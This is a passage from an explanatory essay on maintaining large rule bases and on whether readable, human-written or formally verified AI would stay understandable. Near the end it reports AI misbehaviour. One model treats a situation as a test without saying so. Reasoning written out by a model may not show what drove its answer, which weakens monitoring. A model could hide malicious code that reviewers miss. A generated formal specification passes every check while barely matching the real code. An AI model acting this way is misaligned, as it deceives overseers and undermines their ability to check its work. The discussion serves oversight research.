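Mehrotra needed several groupings of the rules to reach her findings. She compared this to sorting a pack of cards by suit, rank or colour, each of which shows different relationships. *Multi-viewpoint clustering analysis*, which applied the same method to a program that navigated the Space Shuttle during its return to Earth, also concluded that no single way of organising a complex rule base was enough to understand it. In the equipment example, grouping rules by the customer's purchases would put rule 4 with rule 1, because both mention servers. Grouping them by power supply would put rule 4 with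 rule 2, which it stops from firing. A maintainer who looked only at the first grouping could easily miss that conflict between rules 4 and 2.

Even grouping the rules correctly may leave a question that can't be answered from the rules alone. In the 68-rule program, one rule concluded that an expert system was needed only if two conditions were met, while two other rules each reached the same conclusion from just one of those conditions. Either the stricter rule was unnecessary or the other two were too lenient. Mehrotra wrote that experts in the subject would have to decide.

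## Reports from rule bases kept in use for years

XCON is the best-known rule base used for many years. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, used it to check customers' orders and plan how the parts would fit together.

DEC's customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which held up production. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the work with ordinary programs. In December 1978 John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, offered to try a rule base, which he called R1 and DEC later renamed XCON.

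### XCON's growth from 250 rules to 10,000

McDermott's prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. DEC's experts then looked at its results for harder orders and told him what was wrong, and by September 1979 he had about 750 rules. McDermott remarked with some surprise in *The Formative Years* that the program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

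DEC tested the program on 50 recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and 10 of them concerned details that the human staff did not normally work out. Checking the first order took the experts eight hours, and most of the later ones took about an hour each. They judged the program by its output, so they did not need to understand its rules.

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, concluded from the project that refining and extending the knowledge in a rule base is "quite easy". He reasoned that each rule states the situations it applies to, so a new rule will fire when it is relevant. He noted one exception, in which a more specific rule fires first and changes the situation so that the general rule no longer applies. The rack in the equipment example lost its power strip this way. McDermott reduced the risk by giving most rules a condition that named the current subtask, so a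 rule for placing circuit boards could not fire while the program was assigning disc drives.

His claim is believable for the period he was describing. But he had written the rules himself in less than a year, for a single model of computer with about 420 components, so he could usually remember what a rule was for.

DEC's own staff had a harder time. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, one of DEC's AI specialists, writes that the company learned it could not just take the system from the university and keep it running. Most of the engineers in the new maintenance group were not experts in AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. When DEC acquired XSEL, a related rule base for sales staff, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train more people.

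This resembles Naur's compiler, where a new team with good documents still needed the original developers. But it is weaker evidence for his theory, because DEC's engineers had to learn a new programming language as well as an unfamiliar program. DEC's remedy was a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems. Naur would have approved of the apprenticeship, but he would have wanted the trainees to work on the program they were going to maintain.

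XCON kept growing under its new owners:

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Ready for DEC's tests |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 | DEC's staff take over |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | |

The 1987 figures come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The 1988 count comes from *Configuring the Computer System*, University of Auckland course notes based on a two-author article about DEC's systems.

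XCON gained about 1,500 rules in the first three years after the handover and about 3,700 in the next three. Its growth sped up while, as Soloway and colleagues reported, it was becoming harder to change. This is another reason not to infer complexity from growth, which both Lehman's group and their critics had done. DEC may simply have assigned more people to XCON, but these accounts do not give the size of the team from year to year.

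### One of XCON's rules

The Auckland notes include one of XCON's rules in approximate English. It decides whether a certain type of disc drive can go into a cabinet, and it has 14 conditions. They are paraphrased here and sorted by purpose, which the original does not do:

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Deciding when the rule may fire | XCON is at the step of placing optional parts. It has finished with discs on a different type of connection. No similar disc is waiting whose controller is nearer the processor. This disc has no connections yet. Its controller has no disc yet. The ordinary cabinets have no disc spaces left. |
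| Identifying suitable parts | The computer is not one of five listed models. A disc of the right type still needs a place. It needs a cable to a controller. XCON has already chosen the controller. One kind of cable suits both. The catalogue has a suitable cabinet that holds only discs. The order has one that is still unused. Its top space is free. |

If all 14 conditions hold, the rule puts the disc in the top space, connects it to its controller and adds labels to the diagram for the technician who will assemble the system.

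A patient reader can follow this rule, though it is close to the limit of local readability. It is harder to change safely, because six of its conditions concern what other rules have already done or still have to do, and a maintainer has to know those rules to tell whether the conditions are correct. Clancey made the same complaint about MYCIN, where conditions with quite different purposes looked alike on the page.

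The list of five excluded models creates a simpler problem. The only comment on it in the notes is that the rule does not apply to those computers. When DEC brought out a new model, someone had to decide whether to add it to the list, and the rule gave no reason for excluding the other five. If nobody thought about it, the rule would apply to the new model by default. Every other rule with such a list would raise the same question.

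### Why performance held up while changes became harder

Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. Both can be true because XCON's performance is measured by the orders it outputs, which don't show how much work its maintainers do to change it.

Suppose the maintainers rerun a set of old orders after every change and repair any errors before they release the new version. In one year a typical change upsets one other rule, and some years later it upsets four. They then have much more to repair, but the factory receives configurations that are just as good as before. A company can keep doing this for as long as it is willing to pay. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

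DEC had good reason to pay. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Estimates of how much it saved the company each year range from $25 million in those notes to about $40 million in the Auckland notes. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders would still have gone wrong.

If half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed in a year, the maintainers altered about 3,100, or roughly 12 every working day. Much of this change must have come from DEC's product range, since a new disc drive or cabinet needs new rules however good the old ones are. XCON was an E-type program in a business that changed unusually fast, and it fits Lehman's law of continuing change closely.

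The report also gives the law of increasing complexity some support, because it directly concerns how hard the program was to change. But it offers a judgement without a measurement. The rule base had also grown to about eight times its original size, and people would probably find a program that large harder to change even if every part were as orderly as at the start. Soloway and colleagues' account doesn't separate the effect of size from that of repeated change.

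According to the Middlesex notes, the system also needed expensive rewriting to restore its operation. This seems to mean that it had broken down, which is hard to reconcile with satisfactory performance in 1987. Soloway and colleagues are the better source on this point, because one of them, Judith Bachant, had already written about XCON with McDermott, and they were writing while DEC was still using it.

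### The rewrite in RIME

DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME (short for "R1's implicit made explicit"), and writing XCON's successor in it. The implicit part was mostly the order of work, which the original programmers had built into the conditions of individual rules. In *The Taming of R1* (1986), van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott described a fixed cycle for each subtask, in which some rules propose possible next steps, others eliminate unsuitable ones, and others carry out the remaining step. A programmer has to decide which of these jobs a new rule does.

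This is close to what Clancey did when he rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN and stored the diagnostic strategy apart from the medical facts. The separation ought to help with some kinds of change. If XCON failed to consider a certain cabinet, a maintainer could start with the rules that propose cabinets and then check the ones that eliminate them, without searching thousands of others. But the separation could not reduce the number of new products or show why a rule excluded five models of computer.

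Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's potential to make maintenance easier while DEC was still writing the new version, which limits what anyone can conclude from their assessment. A new program written by people who have just spent years thinking about the faults of the old one should be easier to change in almost any language. A better test would examine the new version after several more years of new products and new staff, and ideally compare it with a version of XCON that the same people had reorganised in the old language.

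The disc rule may come from the rewritten system. The Auckland notes describe its original language as one developed from OPS5, the standard rule language of the time, which fits RIME. If the rule does come from that system, six of its conditions still dealt with timing after the rewrite. The notes also link the growth past 10,000 rules to further research on managing large expert systems, so the problem evidently remained.

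### Thyroid reports and ripple-down rules

Paul Compton proposed a different remedy after maintaining a much smaller rule base. In 1984 the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney began using GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that added a diagnostic comment to the results of thyroid blood tests. Specialists agreed with about 96% of its comments at the start and 99.7% after four years of corrections, by which time the rule base had doubled in size.

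So the original rules got 40 reports in every thousand wrong, and reducing that to 3 meant doubling the number of rules. This is much like McDermott's experience with special situations. The added rules also meant that a growing share of the text dealt with rare cases, which a reader has to get through to find the common ones.

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, argued that the trouble came from how experts explain their diagnoses. When specialists see a wrong comment, they give a reason why their own diagnosis is better, rather than describe how they reached it. That reason is good in its context, but programmers had been adding it to the rule base as if it were true in general, and then editing the other rules until everything worked again.

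With ripple-down rules, the new rule stays in its context. An invented set of delivery rules shows how this works:

- If the order has a server, deliver in two days.
  - Except if the address is on an island: five days.
- If the order has only a monitor, deliver in one day.

The exception came from a real order, in which a customer on an island was promised a server in two days. An expert said this was wrong, so the program displayed the order beside the older one that had led to the server rule and prompted the expert to choose a difference between them. The expert chose the island address. The program checks the exception only when the server rule has applied, so it can't affect an order for a monitor, and the older order still gets the same answer as before.

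That protection covers only the cases that the program has stored. If the expert had picked an accidental difference, such as the day of the week, the program would still have handled the two stored orders correctly, but later customers would have received wrong promises until somebody complained.

The method also leads to repetition. The first islander who orders a monitor will be promised delivery in one day, and the expert will have to add the island exception again under the monitor rule. With twenty such rules, there could eventually be twenty copies. If a new ferry cuts the journey to three days, someone has to find every copy or correct each one after a complaint. An ordinary rule base could hold the island exception in one place.

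Users seem to have found the trade-off acceptable. In *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), Compton and colleagues reported that a pathology laboratory added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, during which the system interpreted about six million cases. The laboratory's own pathologists wrote the rules, around 550 a month, as part of their normal work. Some of Compton's co-authors worked for the company that sold the system, and the laboratory had kept using it, so the result may be better than average.

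Probably no one at the laboratory could have predicted what all 16,000 rules would do together, but no one needed to. Each pathologist only had to recognise a wrong comment and name a difference between two patients. Ripple-down rules therefore made a rule base easier to change without making it easier to understand as a whole. This works where an expert checks the results and can quickly spot an error, but it would work poorly for a program whose mistakes nobody notices for months.

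### Firewall rule sets

A firewall is a program or device that decides which traffic may enter or leave a computer network. Administrators control it with a list of rules, and most products apply only the first rule that matches a connection. Suppose one rule admits all traffic from a branch office, and a later rule blocks remote logins from anywhere. Someone at the branch office can still log in remotely, because the firewall never checks the later rule. An administrator who reads only that later rule will believe that all remote logins are blocked.

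Firewalls are useful evidence because ordinary organisations run them, with no research team in attendance. Avishai Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets for 12 kinds of error that contradict well-established security practice. Errors were common, and they were more common in complicated rule sets. He measured complexity as

rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

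where the objects are the named computers, networks and services that the rules refer to, and i is the number of networks connected to the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of networks that traffic can pass between. A firewall with 150 rules, 900 objects and 4 connected networks would score 150 + 900 + 6 = 1,056, so in practice the number of objects can easily dominate.

In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), Wool repeated the work using a revised measure and 84 firewalls from two manufacturers. The firewalls were still poorly configured, and the more complex ones still tended to have more risks. In 2004, firewalls running newer software versions had seemed to have fewer errors, but he did not find this again.

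Some of this correlation is to be expected, because a set of 1,000 rules has more places for a mistake than a set of 50. It would tend to contain more kinds of error even if the administrators had written every rule with equal care. This is the difference between totals and averages again. Wool also looked at each rule set at only one moment, so his results can't show whether any of them had become more complex with age. They do show that people responsible for fairly short lists of simple rules often fail to see what the list as a whole permits, even though a mistake can be expensive.

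### Clinical alerts that stopped working

Hospitals use rules to remind doctors of things they may have forgotten. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one rule suggested a thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, if they had not had a test recently. Then somebody changed the drug's internal code number in another system. The rule still checked for the old number, so it stopped firing for patients with the new one, and nobody noticed for years.

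Adam Wright and colleagues (2016) describe this and three other faults in *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions*. An alert about testing children for lead stopped working after someone accidentally edited its rule. An upgrade to the medical records software set off many irrelevant alerts. An outside service that classified drugs malfunctioned, and doctors received advice to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one.

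In three of the four cases, the hospital's staff had not changed the rule that malfunctioned. Each rule was as readable after the fault as before it, and a reviewer could have checked the amiodarone rule line by line and approved it. An assumption about the rule's surroundings had become false, as Lehman expected of E-type programs. XCON's maintainers at least knew when DEC was about to launch a product, whereas the maintainers of the thyroid alert apparently did not hear about the new code.

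A missing alert is also harder to notice than a wrong one. Doctors complained about the irrelevant alerts because they could see them. Counting how often each rule fires would help, since a sudden drop to zero would look suspicious even to someone without knowledge of thyroids.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed the senior doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 93% had come across at least one such malfunction, and two thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small, and doctors who had seen malfunctions may have been more willing to answer, but the results still make it unlikely that the Boston hospital was unusual.

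### Which rule bases people write about

Most of these reports come from people who had run into a problem and were proposing a solution. Bachant had helped develop RIME when she and her colleagues wrote about XCON's problems, and Compton's account of GARVAN-ES1 introduced ripple-down rules. Their descriptions may still be accurate, and they knew the systems better than any outsider could. But nobody has a reason to publish a paper about a rule base that three people have kept in order for twenty years, so failing ones are more likely to appear in print.

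A second selection effect works in the opposite direction. DEC kept XCON long enough for it to become hard to change because it saved the company a great deal of money. Owners of less valuable rule bases presumably gave up much sooner, and few would have written about it.

A single case, such as the amiodarone alert, proves that a correct and readable rule can fail because another system changed. To learn what share of its alerts are broken, a hospital would need to check a random sample, including alerts that nobody had complained about.

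### Instruction files for AI agents

Software developers have recently begun to write rule sets in ordinary language. Many projects now contain a file of instructions for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which covers how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow. The agent reads this file before starting work.

These files change often. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues on 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects. Developers actively maintained the files through small edits, making more than 10,000 recorded changes, or over four per file on average. Most instructions dealt with what the program should do and how to build it, and few with matters such as security or speed. Another team studied 466 projects and found no agreed way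 of organising the files.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) describes the edits as frequent, small additions and reports that the files are difficult to read. This suggests that the files grow much as XCON did, one special case at a time. Whether developers also prune them is an open question, because a count of edits does not distinguish deleting an obsolete instruction from rewording one.

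Voria and colleagues have planned a study that should help. They intend to sort the edits into the traditional categories of software maintenance, such as correcting faults, adapting to changes elsewhere, improving what exists and adding something new. They will then compare the categories with what happens to the agents' code before the next edit, measured by cyclomatic complexity, coupling and the share of changes that repair faults. The plan draws on work by Trautsch and colleagues, who found in 54 Java projects that changes meant to improve the code consistently reduced its complexity, while changes that corrected faults tended to raise it.

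Two features of the plan will make the results hard to interpret. Developers are likely to edit the instructions just after an agent has done something badly, so the code may look better afterwards only because a run of poor work has ended. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for associations. They also leave out files that the main instruction file refers to. If a developer moves twenty instructions into one of those files, the main file gets shorter, but the agent may still have to follow all twenty.

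Unlike XCON, instruction files have no fixed policy for choosing between rules. Suppose a file contains the line "run every test before you finish", and six months later someone adds "never run the payment tests". A person would guess that the newer line is an exception. A language model will probably treat it as one too, but no published policy guarantees this, and a different model may handle the two lines differently. The automatic checkers of the 1980s can't help, because they depended on rules with an exact form.

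This makes pruning risky as well as tedious. A developer may have added an instruction because one model kept making a certain mistake, and the team's current model may not need it. To find out, the team would have to remove the line and have the agent repeat the same tasks several times, since a model's behavior can vary between runs. If the developer had noted the reason for the line, the team would at least know which tasks to try.

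## The argument that AI written by humans would be understood by humans

Developers write the instruction files for coding agents, but nobody writes the language model that follows them. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers automatically until the network performs well, but leaves no record of what any of them is for. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) describe such systems as more "grown" than "written".

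Some people want AI that consists of readable text because they hope humans would understand an AI system that humans wrote. Long-maintained programs are a fair test of that hope, since people wrote nearly all of them.

### Three versions of the hope

In the oldest version, people write down everything the system needs to know as rules or logical statements. MYCIN and XCON worked this way on narrow subjects, and Cyc, a project begun in 1984, tried to do the same for common sense. Anyone can check why such a system reached a conclusion by looking up the statements it used. Few people still expect this approach to produce general AI. In the 1990s, programs that learned from data overtook rule bases at tasks such as recognising images, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 are all trained networks. Rule bases are still used for narrower jobs, such as hospital alerts.

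Cognitive Emulation, announced in February 2023 by the London AI safety company Conjecture, is a less demanding plan that did not require people to write everything by hand. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes how developers would build a system from components with specific jobs, use language models sparingly, and make the system follow the steps a person would use to solve the same problem. Users could read and edit those steps. The system is meant to be bounded, so that its developers can predict what it can do and keep its abilities within the human range. Conjecture accepted that it would be less powerful than the superintelligence other companies were aiming for.

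Suppose a shop builds a system of this kind to handle refunds. A language model finds the purchase date and the reason for the complaint in a customer's letter, and written rules then determine whether the shop pays. A manager can read the rules and compare the date with the letter, but can't see how the model found the date.

By December 2024, Cognitive Emulation had become the last of five phases in Leahy and Alfour's roadmap. The earlier phases included a new programming language and a way of training models that would let developers track what each model had learned. Leahy and Alfour said they had done a fair amount of work on the final phase, but introduced it as speculation. Conjecture does not seem to have published a newer version of the plan, so in 2026 Cognitive Emulation is still a research aim.

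Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, proposed having a language model write the readable program. People could check the program without trusting the language model, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. His example was medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't test every possible question to make sure. If the model instead wrote an expert system, they might be able to show that no input would lead to that recommendation.

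Skalse thought GPT-4 could already write a decent medical expert system with a little guidance. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so writing the program is no longer the main difficulty. Still, no well-known general AI system has been made this way, and people would have to check far more code than a person could comfortably read.

### From writing the parts to overseeing the whole

The inference from "people wrote it" to "people understand it" combines four claims, and the evidence for them differs:

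| Claim | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Someone understood each part when writing it | Programmers found 88.5% of the errors planted in a method they had just written | They found fewer when a chatbot had helped them write it |
| Someone understands each part now | New developers revived 41% of the open-source projects that had lost their main developers | Programmers forget code and change jobs |
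| Someone understands the whole | Many large programs have fairly independent parts, such as Linux's device drivers | XCON became harder to change, and professionals got about half the questions wrong on a 200-line program |
| The people responsible for oversight understand it | Investigators could explain the Knight Capital loss afterwards | Knight's own staff misjudged their repair during the emergency |

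The first claim is the safest for code that people write themselves. Even so, MYCIN's history shows that an expert can write a correct rule without being able to explain why it is correct. Skalse's proposal does not rely on this claim, because nobody writes the program. Someone checking a generated program is in the same position as a newcomer to old code, and people miss more errors in unfamiliar code than in their own.

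Release histories are mainly relevant to the third claim, and only indirectly, since they don't measure whether anyone understands the code. Their mixed results give no good reason to assume that a hand-written AI system must become too complex to follow. The experiments with coding agents are more relevant to Skalse's proposal, since agents would write the program. These experiments suggest that agents can keep individual functions simple, which again helps mostly with local readability.

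The fourth claim tends to get the least attention. The people responsible for an AI system may include executives, safety staff and government officials, few of whom will read code. One engineer's understanding of the whole system helps a regulator only if the engineer can explain the system and the regulator has reason to trust the explanation.

The pathologists' ripple-down rules showed that people can sometimes oversee a system without understanding all of it. The same approach could work for an AI system that sorts invoices, but it would fail for one that plans a company's strategy, because nobody may know for years whether the advice was bad.

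### Whether intelligence fits into a readable program

Critics of both proposals doubted that a readable program could do the work. They argued that intelligence depends on a vast amount of detail and on rules of thumb that work for no simple reason. Brains and neural networks both seem to work this way, and no expert system has come close to matching them. Someone might write rules for an easy medical case, but unusual cases would keep breaking them. XCON gives this objection some support, because it needed twice as much knowledge about special situations as about the basic task.

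Chess is a useful example because its strategy is much more complicated than its rules. A strong player often sees that a position is good without being able to say why. Similarly, a strong program may have to favour positions with some odd feature just because they have tended to lead to wins.

Skalse replied that a rule can be readable without a deeper justification. For example, the advice that it often helps to solve a maze from the end is clear even to someone who can't explain why it works. He pointed out that any series of "why" questions eventually reaches one that no one can answer. This is a good answer for one rule, but it is less convincing for a large program that has to change, because maintainers need reasons to decide when a rule should stop applying, as MYCIN's tetracycline rule showed.

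One compromise with the critics is to combine readable code with a small neural network. In chess, programmers could write the search through future moves as ordinary code, and a language model could write a thousand short functions that each detect a feature, such as whether White still has both bishops. A network would then only have to weigh the features, so it might be much smaller than one that chose moves by itself, though people would have to test how much smaller. A reader could follow the search and the features but still not know why the program rated one position above another, and those ratings may account for most of its strength.

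Skalse thought the main problem with hand-written AI had been the labour. IBM needed a large team and about four years to build Watson, a system that answered quiz questions, whereas language models might do a thousand years' worth of programming in a weekend. But the people checking the program would have no more time than before. If a programmer writes 10,000 lines a year, a thousand years of work comes to ten million lines. One person reading at the pace of Pennington's professionals would need about 19 years to get through it, and would understand it no better than those professionals understood their 200 lines.

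His most interesting reply is that the objection also applies to the alternative, studying neural networks until people understand them. If researchers could explain a network so fully that a person could follow the explanation and predict everything the network would do, a programmer could turn that explanation into a readable program for the same task. So if no readable program for the task can exist, no such explanation can exist either. One supporter of the proposal added that writing a new program should never be harder than explaining the network, since anyone who explained it would also have the program.

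The logic seems sound, but it shows only that the two projects face the same obstacle, not that either can overcome it. As Skalse acknowledged, a readable program might exist but be practically impossible to find. The argument also applies only to full explanations. Researchers can learn something useful about a network, such as whether it is treating a situation as a test, without being able to rewrite it as a program.

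### Searching, testing and editing the text

Conjecture's founders, Leahy and Alfour, did not assume that readable parts would add up to a readable whole. They discuss Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing small programs, or "skills", that later skills could reuse. People can read each skill, and Leahy and Alfour saw this approach as a promising way to extend an AI system without enlarging the network inside it. Some skills had sensible names, such as `craftChest.js`, but others were badly designed special cases, such as `catchFiveFishSafely.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. They concluded that a system of this kind would become a mess without strict engineering, and wanted to bring back measures such as cyclomatic complexity to control it. Such measures would probably not be enough, because they predict human understanding poorly.

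Defenders of written AI can reply that nobody needs to hold the whole program in mind, because people can search its text, test its parts and edit it. Skalse's homeopathy example shows both the value and the limits of this advantage. If an expert system can only recommend treatments from a fixed list, a reviewer who searches the list and doesn't find homeopathy knows the system can't recommend it, however complicated the rules are.

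But suppose one rule has the system suggest whatever treatment helped the patient before. The reviewer's search will find nothing, because homeopathy appears nowhere in the text, but the system will recommend it to anyone whose records list it as having helped. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to understand enough of the whole system to know that recommendations can come from patients' records as well as from the list.

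The danger is greater if the author is untrustworthy. Skalse accepted that his proposal works only if the language model doesn't hide malicious code that reviewers would miss. A hostile author could deliberately create an interaction like the one that left a rack without its power strip in the equipment example. Skalse still thought that getting a model to write honest software would be easier than making sure a powerful AI agent was safe in general, because writing software is a limited task. That may be true, but reviewers would still have to place some trust in the model.

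### Comparison with trained networks

For written AI to be the better choice, people only have to understand old programs better than they would understand a neural network that did the same job. Leahy and Alfour make this comparison using a former Oracle employee's online account of the company's database code. According to the account, the program had millions of lines and thousands of interacting settings, nobody knew how it all worked, and programmers had to run millions of tests for days after changing a single line. Leahy and Alfour think AI developers are worse off, because Oracle's programmers at least had code and could test small parts of it separately.

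They also argue that code makes it easier to hold people responsible. If Facebook's programmers had written a line that ranked members of an ethnic minority lower, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it, whereas a neural network has no such line. The Knight Capital case supports this, since investigators traced the loss to a counter that someone had moved seven years earlier. But written code can still hide discrimination. A rule that ranked people lower for living in certain districts might have much the same effect without mentioning a minority.

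Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried to make up for the lack of readable code. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into meaningful components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team now focuses on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and the team increasingly had to investigate actual misbehaviour by AI systems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

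One method that has made progress translates a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside a network into a description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the numbers, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true or easy to read. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic now uses such tools for monitoring, although Lindsey writes that they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

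In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most of the individual neurons, or basic units, in very large models. In an early image-recognition network, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the individual parts of networks are far more readable than most researchers thought, so written code has less of an advantage. But knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to predict what the whole network will do, just as knowing the four clear rules was not enough to reveal the missing power strip.

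Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles the readable steps that Conjecture wanted, but the answer need not depend on what the model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the text may become less informative. In the refund system, by contrast, the written rules decide whether to pay, so a manager can read them to see what caused the decision, except for how the language model found the date.

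### Proof in place of reading

Formal verification might make it unnecessary to read most of a program. Someone states a property that the program should have, and a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof that the program has it for every allowed input. A small program, the proof checker, then checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. The AI can make mistakes while writing the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, likewise thinks that AI-written programs leave gaps in people's understanding, so engineers need some other assurance that the programs are correct.

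Until recently, proofs of this kind took too much work for most software. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. A proof covers every input, including those that fuzzing doesn't try.

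EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proofs that 239 test programs using the libraries finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They do not cover every way another program might use the libraries.

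Nobody is going to read these proofs. Reading the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take 25 years at a line a second for 2,000 hours a year. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, which would take about 140 years. A sound checker lets people rely on the result without reading any of the proof, so the result doesn't give them any understanding of the program.

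The property Claude proved is also modest. Swapping the two "if" lines in the delivery-fee function makes it charge members for heavy parcels, but the function never crashes in either order, so a no-crash proof would succeed for both. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs. They break an unstated rule about what the program should do and rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. Similarly, a proof that the software running a language model never crashes would not show what advice the model gives.

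A proof can rule out the swapped version if somebody first writes down that members pay nothing. Verification could help oversight most here, because a property can be short even if the program is long. Knight's managers could have understood the statement "no order may buy more shares than the customer asked for" without reading any of SMARS. Anyone who tried to prove it after 2005 would have failed, and might have discovered that Power Peg no longer stopped. But a proof about the new code of 2012 could have succeeded while the eighth server kept running the old code.

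Keles points out that some kinds of quality are hard to state as properties. Engineers can specify what a car's engine should do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat, and he thinks the parts of a program closest to its users are more like the seat. Lehman similarly said that an E-type program has no complete specification. A requirement such as "gives good medical advice" seems closer to the seat than to the engine. Keles would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

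Somebody also has to check that the proof is about the right program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude's model passed every check, but it was very close to one already published in a research paper on the general method and had little to do with etcd's code. Such specifications from the leading language models were almost always grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in showing that customers need expert help, but their examples are specific enough to judge.

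In one mathematical example, researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, and asked it to write the claim in formal language. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would accept the proof, so a person would have to notice that the added condition had made the theorem useless.

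Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries avoid part of this problem because they are about the compiled code itself, so nobody has to trust a translation of the program into another language. People still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, and the software a proof relies on can also be faulty. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, and found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. The proof did not cover that software.

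Properties need maintenance as well. If the shop decides to charge members for heavy parcels, the old statement that members pay nothing becomes false, and a correct change to the code will fail the proof. The maintainer then has to decide whether the code or the statement is wrong. This is easy with one function, but with thousands of statements that an AI system wrote years ago, the maintainer would need to know which ones still describe what the shop wants, and can't learn that from the proofs.
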